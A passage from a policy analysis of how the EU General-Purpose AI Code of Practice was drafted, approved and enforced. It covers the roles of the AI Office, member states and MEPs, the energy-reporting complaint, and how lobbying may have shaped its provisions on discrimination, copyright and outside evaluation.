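The outcome of the complaint is unclear. In 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, named three ongoing inquiries about AI in the EU administration, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. They concerned AI standards, experts' use of AI to assess funding bids, and possible gaps between the AI Act and the Code. None was about the consultants, and neither were any of the integrity cases in the European Ombudsman's report for 2025. Anjinho may have closed the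 complaint without an inquiry, since her office handled 3,490 new complaints that year and opened only 492 inquiries. This doesn't show that she cleared the consultants or found fault with the Commission.

Earlier complaints of this kind had different outcomes. In 2020 the Ombudsman of the time examined the Commission's contract with BlackRock, a large investment company, to study how EU banking rules could take account of environmental and social goals. She found that the company's offer raised concerns, but found no maladministration by the Commission (European Ombudsman, 2020). She did think the Commission should have been "more vigilant", as Agence Europe reported in *Commission should have been “more vigilant” in the ‘BlackRock’ case*. In a later case about another study, the Commission terminated the contract after the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry, so she closed the inquiry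 without ruling on the conflict.

The EU has since changed its procurement law to exclude bidders with professional conflicts of interest, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ethics standards in the EU administration*. The complaint about the Code may therefore have had a stronger legal basis than the one about BlackRock, if the new rules applied to a contract awarded under a 2022 framework agreement.

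Even a quick decision against the consultants would have come too late to help participants whose comments they had summarised badly, because the last period for written comments had ended more than two months before the campaigners complained. The AI Office could have published the consultants' tasks and declared ties before the first draft. It could also have sent participants the summaries of their comments, since they would have noticed an omission sooner than any ombudsman could.

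## What part belongs to governments, regulators and parliaments?

The Chairs could write a code, but public bodies had to give it legal effect. Public bodies also had to bring the participants together, supervise the companies afterwards and arrange for revisions. The AI Office takes part in all of this work, while the member states and the European Parliament have a much smaller role.

| Public role | Who held it for the Code | Power | What goes wrong without it |
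|---|---|---|---|
| Convening | AI Office | Chose the Chairs, the admission rules and the timetable | Companies write a code among themselves, or nobody writes one |
| Drafting | The Chairs, with legal advice from the AI Office | Settled the wording | Drafters may write measures that conflict with the law or that no regulator can check |
| Approving | AI Office and AI Board; since July 2026 the Commission, after hearing the Board | Decides whether companies may rely on a code to show compliance | A company could use a weak text as proof that it obeys the law |
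| Enforcing | The Commission, through the AI Office | Can demand information and impose fines | A company that breaks its promise risks only its reputation |
| Revising | AI Office | Can encourage and organise a review | Mistakes and outdated measures stay in the text |

### The AI Office's influence on the wording

The AI Office left the writing to the Chairs but gave them legal advice, sometimes together with the Commission's copyright unit. In a box in the second draft, the Office pointed out that the AI Act already defines systemic risk and suggested that the Chairs' thoughts on the definition might fit better in its own guidelines.

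Legal advice can work as a veto, as it did when the Code lost its provisions on public transparency a week before publication. The Chairs had little choice if the organisers were right about the law, but participants had almost no time to answer the legal argument, so the provisions may have been lost to a mistake. The AI Office could avoid this next time by publishing its legal advice with each draft.

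The Chairs did not always write what the Commission wanted, so the AI Office is not solely responsible for the text. But outsiders will struggle to find out who insisted on a particular sentence, because each Chair signed a declaration not to disclose details of the drafting until 10 July 2030 unless the AI Office agrees in writing. Until then, the Office decides whether the Chairs may explain the text, including any parts it pressed them to change.

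No single person was responsible for the whole document, either. The AI Office had planned to have one Chair coordinate the working groups but never did. The European Commission now describes the Code as "three separately authored chapters".

### Should the same office convene and enforce?

Companies benefit when the office that explains a measure during drafting also judges compliance later, because they can plan around the AI Office's explanation. The Office also learns which commitments companies find hard and why, which should help it read their reports critically. A separate organiser with no enforcement experience might accept commitments that sound strict but that an investigator could not check.

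The combination also gives the AI Office reasons to be lenient. It needed companies to sign, because a code with few signatures would have looked like a failure. It still has reason to keep them happy, since they can withdraw at any time. And if an investigation revealed that a measure in the Code was too weak to prevent harm, the Office would have to admit that it had judged the Code adequate.

Companies also have reason to worry, because an engineer who admits in a workshop that a safety test misses dangerous abilities may be speaking to a future investigator. The Chatham House rule bars participants from revealing who said it, but officials in the room will still remember. The Commission could assign different staff to workshops and investigations, but it would then lose some of the knowledge that makes combining the two useful.

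On balance, the AI Office can reasonably do both jobs, provided someone else has a real say in whether the finished text is good enough, as the member states did in 2025.

### Member states and the AI Board

Codes of practice grew out of a proposal by national governments. In November 2023, while the EU institutions were negotiating the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed imposing "un-tested norms" on the most general models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. Neither the Council, where the governments sit, nor the Parliament had included codes of practice in its version of the Act. The negotiators added them in the trilogue, the closed talks in which the Parliament, the Council and the Commission agree on a final text.

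However, the member states were not ready when the drafting began. The AI Board and its group on general-purpose models started work only at the end of 2024, after the Chairs had begun writing. Article 56 let the AI Office invite national authorities to take part, but no national authority for the Act was operating before the Chairs finished.

The Code therefore lost the enforcement experience that most of the Chairs, as researchers, could not easily supply themselves.

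Individual governments still had access, as Peukert's meetings with Germany, Italy and Finland in June 2025 show. The French company Mistral AI and the German company Aleph Alpha both signed the Code, so the French and German governments have an industry to protect as well as citizens. A joint opinion from all 27 states is less likely to favour one company than a private meeting with one state.

Observer status seems right for foreign public bodies such as the national AI safety institutes, which study and test advanced models. An institute that has tested a model can warn the Chairs if a proposed test no longer works. But it answers to another country's government, so it has no good claim to decide what an EU law should require.

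### The Parliament's letter and the American one

Article 56 does not mention the Parliament, which had no vote on the Code. The Chairs still consulted MEPs in each drafting round, but the MEPs could only try to persuade them.

In March 2025 several of the MEPs who had negotiated the AI Act tried to persuade the Commission by writing to Commissioner Henna Virkkunen about the third draft of the code. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* puts the number of signatories at seven and describes them all as rapporteurs or shadow rapporteurs, the members who lead the work on a bill for the Parliament or for their own political group. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) mentions only "a group" that included the rapporteur Brando Benifei.

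The MEPs objected that the draft made it "entirely voluntary" to assess and reduce various risks to fundamental rights and democracy. They wrote that this "was never the intention of the trilogue agreement", and warned of models that might help foreign governments interfere in elections or spread illegal content. They called it dangerous and undemocratic to narrow an agreed law through a code of practice.

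The Parliament negotiators' account of what was intended carries political weight but proves little in law, because a court would start from the wording that the Parliament and the Council adopted. Outsiders also can't check the account, because the trilogue left no public record, and the Council's negotiators may remember the talks differently.

The MEPs had a better argument about the method. If the Act covers too many risks, the Parliament and the Council can vote publicly to narrow it, and voters can hold them responsible, whereas thirteen appointed experts have no such mandate. Still, the legislature had left the detail to a code, so somebody had to interpret the Act's general wording. It is hard to say when an interpretation becomes an amendment, and in their letter the MEPs offered no test beyond their own memory of the negotiations.

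The Parliament could not reject the code, so MEPs urged Virkkunen to reject, "if necessary", any version that failed to protect society from systemic risks. When the final text appeared in July, leading MEPs called it a compromise that kept the core protections despite intense lobbying.

In April 2025 the US Mission to the EU, the American diplomatic office in Brussels, pressed the Commission from the other side with a letter opposing the Code. The United States had a legitimate interest, since many of the companies concerned are American. But a diplomatic letter differs from a comment on a feedback form, because officials may weigh it together with disputes over trade or defence, and other participants have no chance to correct it.

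The letter did not stop the Code, which the Commission published less than three months later with all three chapters. It may have contributed to smaller concessions that outsiders can't trace. For the next version, the AI Office could ask foreign governments for written technical objections, publish them, and let the participants reply.

### How a code gets approved

After the Chairs delivered the Code on 10 July 2025, the AI Office and the AI Board had to assess whether it adequately covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55. They published a positive assessment on 1 August, the day before those duties began to apply. Companies could therefore use the Code to show compliance.

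Until a few weeks earlier, companies could not be sure that this assessment would be enough. The Act refers to an "approved" code, and it uses "approve" only for a second, more formal procedure. The Commission's questions and answers suggested that a code needed this formal approval before companies could rely on it. On 18 July, eight days after the Code appeared, the Commission made clear in its guidelines that a positive assessment was sufficient.

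The formal procedure for giving the Code "general validity" in the EU was an implementing act, a binding Commission decision that applies a law without changing it. The Commission could have proposed one, and a committee of member-state representatives would have voted on it. The AI Act did not define general validity. On one reading, every provider, including those that had refused to sign, would have had to use the Code to prove compliance, so Meta could no longer have relied on its own methods.

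That would have been a drastic step for a text written as a voluntary tool, and the Commission had not taken it by February 2026. The EU legislature then abolished the option through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. According to a recital in the text published by the Council of the EU (2026), approving codes by implementing act is "not strictly necessary" because they have limited legal effect. The recital also confirms that providers may rely on a code once it has a positive assessment, which settles the earlier confusion.

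A drawback of the simpler procedure is that the member states lost their committee vote, and the AI Board now only advises on whether a code is adequate. The institution that organises the drafting and enforces the result can therefore also approve it over the member states' objections. If it does, it should at least publish the Board's opinion and its own reasons for disagreeing.

The Commission could write common rules itself if the code failed, but it never needed to. The recital listing the powers that the legislature removed in July 2026 does not include this power, so it could still matter if the AI Office rejects a revised code. Commission officials would then write the text, and Article 56 does not oblige them to bring back the Chairs or the Plenary.

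### The energy-reporting case

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green MEP, complained about the Code's treatment of energy data and found how hard it is to get a single measure corrected. Under the AI Act, providers must document how much energy a model uses. A provider that doesn't know the figure can base it on the computing resources it used, according to *Energy and resource efficiency* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. The Code's standard documentation form also covers energy, but it exempts companies that lack the data.

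On 29 July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU lawmaker slams AI Act’s code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'* that Lagodinsky had called this exemption a loophole that violated the Act and wanted the Commission to fix it in the adequacy assessment. The AI Office and the Board published their positive assessment three days later, and the exemption stayed.

The seriousness of the loophole depends on why the data are missing. A company that knows how many chips it used and for how long can make an estimate, and the Act seems to expect one. A company that rents its computing power may know much less about the hardware. According to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*, the Commission thinks a full picture of energy efficiency requires data on computing resources, electricity consumption and hardware. The drafters therefore had a practical reason to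 allow some flexibility, but a wide exemption would reward companies for not asking their suppliers for the data.

In October Lagodinsky complained to the European Ombudsman that the exemption made the transparency duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*). He overstated the problem. The duty is in the Act, and following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance, so the AI Office can still ask a signatory for the figure. But the signatory could reasonably reply that the same Office had told it the Code was adequate.

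The Commission replied to Lagodinsky that it could judge the Code only as a whole, which makes some sense. If officials could rewrite any sentence after the Chairs had finished, the Chairs' independence would mean little, and companies might be bound by a text they had not signed.

But the Commission could have criticised the exemption without rewriting it. To judge whether a code covers the legal duties, an assessor has to compare it with each duty. The published assessment reportedly addressed one omission, the missing key performance indicators, and explained why it was acceptable. The AI Office and the Board could have addressed energy in the same way, either by calling the Code adequate except on this point or by warning companies that using the exemption might not satisfy the Act.

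Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026) reports that Teresa Anjinho, the Ombudsman, opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, she asked the Commission to respond to the concerns about energy and explain why it believed it had no power to assess individual parts of the Code. She also asked how it would decide whether to adopt an implementing act, which Lagodinsky had suggested as a way to apply the Code uniformly across the EU. She requested a first meeting by 20 March.

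While the inquiry was open, the legislature abolished implementing acts for codes, so Anjinho's last question mattered much less in practice. On 8 October 2026 she announced that she had closed the case. She encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives on energy data, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026). An ombudsman can investigate and recommend, but cannot order the Commission to change a code.

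By then, more than 14 months had passed since Lagodinsky first objected. The Chairs had finished their work, and the Commission believed it could not amend their text. The Parliament could change the Act, but the Act already contained the duty that Lagodinsky wanted companies to follow. Even public authorities seem unsure whose text the code is. The Bundesnetzagentur writes that the AI Board published the transparency chapter, although the Chairs wrote it and the Commission published it.

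A solution may come from outside the Code. In spring 2026 the Commission consulted on how to measure the energy AI uses in training and operation, as part of a study that may also lead to an energy label. With an agreed method, fewer companies could plausibly say they couldn't estimate their consumption. But the form would still contain the exemption until someone revised it.

The next code could include a correction procedure. If the AI Board or an MEP showed that a measure conflicted with the Act, the AI Office would have to ask the Chairs for new wording within, say, two months. Participants could comment on that one measure, and each signatory could decide whether to accept the new wording. The Chairs would keep control of the text, and complainants would know where to send their complaints.

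### Who interprets the Code now?

Many of the Code's commitments are general enough that their effect depends on how the AI Office and the companies interpret them. Much of the discussion about interpretation now takes place in the Signatory Taskforce, which the European Commission says is meant to ensure that companies apply the Code coherently. The Vademecum contains the taskforce's rules of procedure and list of members.

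The signatories sit on the Taskforce because they must carry out the commitments. The Commission's description mentions no seats for civil society, rightsholders, downstream companies or the Chairs. The Taskforce therefore looks much like the provider workshops, except that the people who wrote the Code no longer run the discussion.

For many questions this does little harm. If companies want to know what format to use for a report, nobody else needs to be there. But suppose the members discuss how much effort a company must make to keep pirated books out of its training data. A lenient answer could weaken the copyright chapter without any change to its text, and rightsholders would have no chance to object. The AI Office could publish a draft of any interpretation that affects other people's interests and allow a few weeks for comments.

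The European Commission also publishes detailed studies of individual commitments. One of them, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026), examines how companies should interpret Commitment 8 of the safety chapter. This commitment requires signatories to divide the management of systemic risk into four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. Signatories must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy attitude to risk.

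The study interprets the commitment much as a lawyer would interpret a statute, by examining the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and the purpose. It also applies lessons from other industries in which mistakes can kill people. It concentrates on the four responsibilities, which it finds most in need of clarification, and turns its conclusions into a detailed checklist.

A checklist can matter a great deal in practice. For example, a company's head of risk assurance, who checks whether the safety process works, might report to the manager in charge of releasing new models. The company may think it has met the commitment because somebody holds the title, but an investigator may think that nobody can check a process properly while working for the person whose product depends on the result. If a Commission publication supports the investigator's view, a cautious company will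 probably reorganise, even though the publication does not bind it.

Such studies make the Code easier to follow, and anyone can read and criticise them, unlike a private conversation in the Taskforce. But if the Chairs had put the same checklist into a draft, the whole Plenary could have commented on it. The Commission should at least invite comments before its investigators start using a checklist as their standard.

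### Enforcement and the next revision

The AI Office's work has grown since it gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus gave it sole responsibility for many AI products that run on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group, and for AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. According to a recital in the text from the Council of the EU, the Commission should give the Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise. That depends on the EU budget, which the Parliament and the Council adopt each year, so MEPs can influence whether anyone enforces a code even though they can't vote on it.

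The amendment also lets a national authority ask the AI Office to take measures if the Office fails to act against an AI product that it alone supervises. The Office must reply within four months that it intends to act or explain why not. The recital describing this procedure covers AI systems, meaning finished products, and does not mention the models they are built on. A similar right for the AI Board to demand an answer about a model provider would help make up for the Board's weaker role in approving codes.

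The Commission is still writing the procedure for fines. Under draft rules from October 2026, it would have five years to impose a fine, and each of six kinds of investigative step would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). If a provider broke its duties in September 2026, the Commission would normally have until September 2031 to fine it. An investigative step in September 2030 would extend the deadline to September 2035, and further steps could extend it to September 2036 at the latest.

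This gives a small office more time for complicated cases, but a fine imposed ten years late would do little for the people a model harmed, and the company might have stopped selling the model long before. The draft would let companies see the investigation file only through outside advisers. That would protect business secrets in the file, but a small provider may find such advisers expensive.

The first of the AI Office's two-yearly reviews should take place by the summer of 2027. By then the Office will have received reports from signatories and answers to its requests for information, so it will know better than anyone which commitments companies find impossible and which they satisfy with a few lines of text. If it does not share this knowledge, the next drafters and participants will again have to rely on what the companies tell them. It could publish a summary of the problems, without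 company names, before inviting proposals for changes.

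## Did the choice of participants change what the code says?

Participants commented on three drafts, and the Chairs rewrote the text after each round. Any effect of the comments should be easiest to see in provisions on which companies and other groups wanted opposite things. They disagreed, for example, about copyright checks on datasets that providers get from someone else, about whether large-scale illegal discrimination counts as a systemic risk, and about whether outsiders must evaluate a model before its release. These provisions aren't typical of the Code, because people lobby hardest over the measures that affect them most.

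| Provision | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | On the list of systemic risks | Still on the compulsory list | On a list for "potential consideration" | Not on the compulsory list, but signatories must consider risks to fundamental rights |
| Copyright checks on third-party datasets | "Reasonable copyright due diligence" before a contract | Assurances from the supplier, or else a check of random samples | "Reasonable efforts" to learn whether crawlers obeyed robots.txt | No check |
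| Outside evaluation before release | A broader role for outsiders than in the second draft | Only in residual cases | Required, with exceptions | Required, with exceptions |

### Discrimination as a systemic risk

The first draft named six types of systemic risk, including large-scale illegal discrimination, according to Mondaq's *EU Unveils First Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital-rights group, called the limit to "large-scale" discrimination unnecessary. It also argued that the drafters had given too much weight to theoretical catastrophes and too little to the evidence of serious bias in existing models.

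The Chairs kept discrimination on the compulsory list in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, citing as one example a model that passes discriminatory patterns on to many products built on it. But the considerations they published for the list included whether a risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities and whether a provider can assess it. Discrimination fits neither well, because much simpler software can discriminate and the harm often depends on how a customer uses the model.

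Several providers made this argument in a confidential joint paper, *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*. They wrote that large-scale discrimination was "not specific to a model's high-impact capabilities" and was especially difficult to measure in the model itself. They also noted that the Chairs had already raised its removal as an open question on the feedback form. Google's German subsidiary sent the paper to Germany's digital ministry on 25 February 2025, two weeks before the third draft appeared, according to Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle* (2025), an entry in the German lobbying register.

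Corporate Europe Observatory saw confidential papers in which Google and Microsoft made this request in identical wording, and concluded that the two competitors had coordinated. The joint paper supports that conclusion. It describes itself as the companies' "shared feedback" and contains the same phrases about copyright that the group quoted from Google's and Microsoft's papers. The two companies probably submitted the same document or copied from it.

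Rights groups coordinated too, but they published their March letter, so companies could answer it. The providers' paper was confidential, so a discrimination researcher could not dispute its claims about measurement. Still, the identical wording shows only that the companies worked together, not that they persuaded the Chairs.

In the third draft, the Chairs moved discrimination to the optional list. Providers had to assess that risk only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) called this a narrow reading of the AI Act, whose preamble mentions harmful bias and discrimination.

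One company then used the same argument against another risk. Its *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* repeated the joint paper's sentence almost word for word but replaced discrimination with harmful manipulation, which the company also wanted to make optional. The paper went to the German economics ministry on 8 April, according to Lobbyregister (2025). The register entry listing the paper has the same timestamp, to the second, as a change to Lobbyregister's *Microsoft Deutschland GmbH* (2025), so the company was probably Microsoft.

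The Chairs did not accept the argument this time. The final Code requires every signatory with a systemic-risk model to assess harmful manipulation, along with cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

Discrimination did not return to that list. But signatories must also look for other systemic risks and, in doing so, consider risks to fundamental rights, with non-discrimination given as an example. Suppose employers across Europe use a model that ranks women's job applications below men's. Under the second draft, the provider had to treat large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. Under the third, it could have left the risk out by arguing that weaker models discriminate in the same way. Under the final Code, it has to consider the risk but may still conclude that it isn't systemic. Rights groups therefore recovered part of what they had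 lost in March.

### Copyright checks on other people's datasets

Providers often train models on datasets that somebody else collected. If the collector copied pirated books, a provider can train on them without visiting a pirate site.

The first draft, as quoted by COMMUNIA, required providers to carry out "reasonable copyright due diligence" before signing a contract for a dataset. It also encouraged them to ask the supplier how it had respected rightsholders' opt-outs.

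The second draft was much more demanding. For private datasets, it required providers to seek assurances about the copyright status of the contents and lawful access to them, and to check whether those assurances were plausible. If providers could not get sufficient assurances, they had to study the dataset's description and a random sample of its contents.

The providers asked the Chairs to delete this measure. They argued in their joint paper that a company may have no way to question the makers of a public dataset, and that the measure reversed the burden of proof by making developers show that they had not infringed copyright. The Chairs had already dealt with much of the first objection by allowing companies to examine samples instead. The second is overstated because a voluntary code can't change who has to prove infringement in court, although the records that companies kept under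 it might have helped a rightsholder bring a case.

The copyright section of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* only required a provider using a supplier's dataset to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the crawlers that collected the data had followed robots.txt. Looking at the supplier's website could be enough. This check was much narrower than finding out whether the supplier had obtained the works lawfully, since a collection of pirated novels uploaded as a single file might involve no crawler at all. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the non-profit Open Future warned that the draft left the downloading of pirated books outside the Code's scope.

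Rightsholders wanted the Chairs to move in the opposite direction. Börsenverein (2025), the German book trade association, objected that the third draft settled open legal questions at authors' expense. It added that a lenient text could also hurt companies, which might follow the Code and still face private lawsuits.

The final Code drops the check on third-party datasets. The law firm William Fry's *EU Publishes Final Draft of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* calls the deletion a "practical blind spot", although copyright law still applies to the data.

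The rules on what models produce became somewhat more favourable to rightsholders. In the second draft, signatories promised "best efforts" to prevent the kind of training that makes a model reproduce protected works. The third draft required only "reasonable efforts" to mitigate the risk that a model memorises works and repeatedly produces infringing copies. Under the final text, providers must use technical safeguards to prevent infringing copies of training material. The providers had argued in their joint paper that such risks were better mitigated in the products built on a model.

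In the joint paper, the providers asked the Chairs to remove or weaken several other copyright measures, and the Chairs partly did so in the third draft. They narrowed the requirement of lawful access to a promise not to bypass barriers such as paywalls, and limited the ban on crawling pirate sites to those that European courts or authorities had recognised as such. But they kept the duty to honour opt-outs other than robots.txt, including the words "best efforts", which the providers had wanted to replace with "reasonable efforts". They also kept the contact point for rightsholders and dropped an exemption for small companies from the complaints procedure.

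The third draft still required providers to prohibit copyright-infringing uses of their models in their terms, except for models under a free and open-source licence. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore overstated the change when it reported that a prohibition on "copyright infringing uses of the model" had become a promise of reasonable efforts. The Chairs had weakened a separate measure, on memorisation.

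### Outside evaluation before release

A company that tests its own model has a reason to stop testing once the results are good enough for release. An outside evaluator has less reason to stop then, but needs access to the model and enough time to test it.

In CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, written after the second draft, Laura Caroli called the change to the rules on outside evaluation probably the most notable one in industry's favour. The Chairs had added a decision tree under which providers needed outside assessors only in residual cases. They also stated that an assessment before release was not the "de facto preapproval" that providers had feared. Companies were not united, however. According to Caroli, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted outside assessment to be mandatory, as did organisations focused on catastrophic risks.

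Scientists had also been asking for more outside testing. In March 2024, before the drafting began, more than 350 researchers and others signed an open letter asking AI companies to protect people who test models independently and in good faith. They were mainly concerned with research on models already in use, so the letter is stronger evidence of support for outside scrutiny in general than for a compulsory check before release.

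In their joint paper, the providers wanted to go further than the second draft and make outside assessment optional. They wrote that the Code should encourage it only if a company lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself and could not show that its model posed no more risk than those already on the market. They also wanted to limit evaluators to an API, the interface through which outside software sends requests to a model. The second draft would have let some evaluators see the model's inner workings, which the providers called a "red line" because of the risk to security and intellectual property.

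The Chairs' third draft required outside assessment before release unless a company could show that its model was sufficiently safe. techUK (2025), a British technology trade association, called this emphasis on independent experts important. But *Key Considerations*, a paper from one company, asked the Chairs to encourage outside assessment instead of requiring it. It argued that the AI Act's preamble allows internal or external testing, and that there are few qualified assessors and no established standards for judging them.

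The think tank interface proposed a different answer to the shortage, recommending outside assessment by default, with an exemption only if a company failed to find a qualified assessor in a four-week search. It argued that reliable demand for evaluations would encourage new organisations to enter the market, whereas an optional system would give them little reason to invest.

The final Code again makes outside evaluation the default. A provider may skip it if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already gone through the process, or if it can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days.

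Parts of this result are similar to what several groups requested. The time limit matches interface's proposal, and the default matches what safety organisations wanted. The exemption for comparably safe models resembles one of the providers' two conditions. But the providers had proposed that condition as part of an optional system, so they did not get the change they wanted most.

### Why a match between a request and a change does not prove influence

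The Chairs had their own reasons for changing the text. They wrote in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the AI Act had "principally guided" them on what the Code should cover. They might have removed a measure without any company asking if they decided that the Act did not support it. This is plausible for the dataset checks, because the Act requires providers to have a copyright policy but does not mention investigating suppliers.

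The law is a less convincing explanation for the changes on discrimination. The Act's definition of systemic risk was the same in December, March and July, but the Chairs treated discrimination differently each time. Either they changed their reading of the definition or they gave more weight to something else. Comments or the AI Office's legal advice may have led them to reconsider.

Expert judgement could also explain some changes. Several Chairs had studied how to evaluate AI models, so they probably knew that outside testing is useful before any think tank told them. On this provision, the AI Office's choice of drafters may have mattered more than its choice of commenters. A group of product managers given the same comments might well have accepted the companies' argument that evaluation methods were too immature.

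Political pressure increased between the second and third drafts. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, US Vice President JD Vance warned at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that European regulation could kill the technology. At the summit, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden", a week after Meta and Google had criticised it. The third draft followed in March with weaker measures on discrimination and datasets. But the Chairs also strengthened outside evaluation in that draft, so the pressure did not weaken every part of the Code.

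Groups with opposing interests sometimes make similar requests. COMMUNIA objected to the first draft's measure on preventing outputs that resemble protected works because it could interfere with legitimate uses such as quotation or parody. Providers objected to the second draft's version because they considered it vague and outside the AI Act. When the Chairs softened the wording in March, they may have been responding to one group, both or neither.

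Requests and changes can also match by coincidence. If the Chairs cut a third of the Code's measures simply to make it shorter, a company that had asked for 30 deletions would see about ten of them in the next draft, even if the Chairs had never read its comments. The third draft was partly intended to simplify the Code. A list of successful requests is therefore weak evidence of influence unless the failed requests are listed too.

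Companies can also influence a text without commenting on it. If the Chairs left out a measure because they expected providers to refuse to sign, there would be no request on record, and comparing comments with drafts would understate the companies' power.

Providers can influence the code through persuasion or pressure, but only pressure is a reason to distrust the result. The Chairs might drop a test because a provider shows that it doesn't work, which is what consultation is for, or because the provider threatens not to sign, in which case the text reflects bargaining power. The published drafts would look the same either way.

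The Chairs used boxes throughout the second draft to describe their main changes and sometimes give the reason, for example that "some respondents" had found the structure of the safety framework unclear. They did not identify the respondents or say which arguments they had rejected.

The AI Office could help readers tell the possible causes apart by publishing the comments with their dates, the Chairs' reasons, its own legal advice and the working versions between drafts. If a working version from early January already treated discrimination as optional, comments that arrived on 15 January could not have caused the change. If the change followed a legal opinion, the law would be the better explanation. If the Chairs had written that an argument about measurement convinced them, specialists could check whether that argument was correct. Interviews could fill some gaps, but the Chairs' confidentiality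 agreements limit what they can disclose until 2030.

### What studies of other consultations found

Political scientists have faced the same problem in the United States, where agencies usually publish a proposed rule, collect public comments and then issue a final rule. Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, studied more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Businesses had submitted about 57% of the comments and public interest groups about 6%. The researchers recorded whether each comment asked for more or less regulation and whether the final rule moved in that direction.

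They found that business comments were associated with changes in the final rules and that other comments generally were not. The association was stronger where businesses were a larger share of commenters. This is better evidence than a few striking matches between comments and rules, because the researchers also counted the requests that failed. But it doesn't prove that the comments caused the changes, since agencies may have agreed with businesses for other reasons.

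The results do not transfer directly to the Code. US agencies write the rules themselves, must respond to significant comments and can lose in court if they ignore them. The companies they regulate must follow the final rule. For the Code, outside experts wrote the text, comments were confidential and companies could refuse to sign. Providers could also make their case in their own workshops, which a count of written comments would miss. Measuring only whether a rule became stricter would also miss changes like the one to the dataset checks, where the drafters altered the question companies had to ask.

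Research on the EU gives a different picture of business influence. Heike Klüver's *Lobbying in the European Union* (2013) compared the positions of about 2,700 interest groups on 56 policy issues with the Commission's proposals and found no general advantage for business. Groups did better when their side as a whole supplied more information and had more economic power and public support. In *Interest Group Success in the European Union* (2015), Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall studied 70 legislative proposals and found that business was often less successful than citizens' groups. They attributed this partly to companies' frequent opposition to changes that the EU institutions wanted.

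Both EU studies concern proposed laws, which elected politicians debate in public, so they may not apply to a technical code written by experts. But Klüver's point about coalitions fits the three provisions fairly well. Industry was most united on copyright. One non-profit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to" resistance on copyright. On outside evaluation, the head of a leading provider agreed with the safety groups, and the companies' request failed. Three provisions are too few to test the theory, but they suggest that treating industry as a single bloc would be a mistake.

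### Opposing verdicts on the text

Some of the harshest criticism addressed the third draft, so it should not count as a judgement on the final Code. Writing for the Centre for European Policy, a think tank, Küsters warned in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP* that US companies' influence could reduce the project to a document that merely legitimised existing practices. Twelve digital industry associations thought the same draft was still too burdensome. They called it "encouraging" but "still insufficient", according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*.

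Rightsholders continued to object after July. A broad coalition of European creators' and publishers' organisations called the final Code and its accompanying documents a missed opportunity to protect their work. Their complaint is well founded on third-party datasets, because the final text has no check for these, even though the Chairs had designed one that did not require providers to examine every work.

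Meta complained that the Code went beyond the AI Act. This criticism is unconvincing on discrimination and datasets, where the final text is weaker than the second draft, but it is stronger on outside evaluation. The Act requires providers to evaluate their models but does not require outsiders to do it, and its preamble mentions internal testing as an option. The Chairs could reply that companies are free to prove compliance another way, but a company that relies only on its own tests might have trouble convincing the AI Office once the Code has made outside evaluation the norm.

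Other industry groups were more favourable. Bitkom (2025), the German digital industry association, thought the final text was simpler than the first drafts and closer to the law, but still found the testing duties vague and the paperwork excessive. BSA (2025), which represents software companies such as Microsoft and Adobe, welcomed the added flexibility and the better protection of trade secrets. The MEPs who had criticised the third draft accepted the final text as a compromise.

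Criticism from both sides doesn't show that the Code is balanced, because authors and Meta were largely judging different measures. The copyright chapter could be too weak while the safety chapter demands more than the law does. Praise from industry is also ambiguous, since a trade association may like a text because lobbying weakened it or because the drafters corrected legal mistakes.

### How much did participation matter for each provision?

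**AI companies probably influenced the decision to drop the check on third-party datasets.** They asked the Chairs to delete it, while rightsholders wanted stronger protection. The Chairs first narrowed the check and then removed it. They had twice written a broader version, which suggests that they did not initially think the law ruled it out. The best alternative explanation is that the AI Act does not address suppliers. The available evidence can't show whether the companies succeeded through legal argument or through the threat of not signing.

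**Companies may have contributed to weakening the code's treatment of discrimination, and their opponents probably helped to reverse part of that change.** The Chairs were already considering removal when the providers asked for it, so the lobbying papers alone can't explain the third draft. Rights risks partly returned in July, after civil society and MEPs protested publicly. The Act's definition had not changed, so their influence is the most likely explanation, although the AI Office may have revised its legal advice at the same time.

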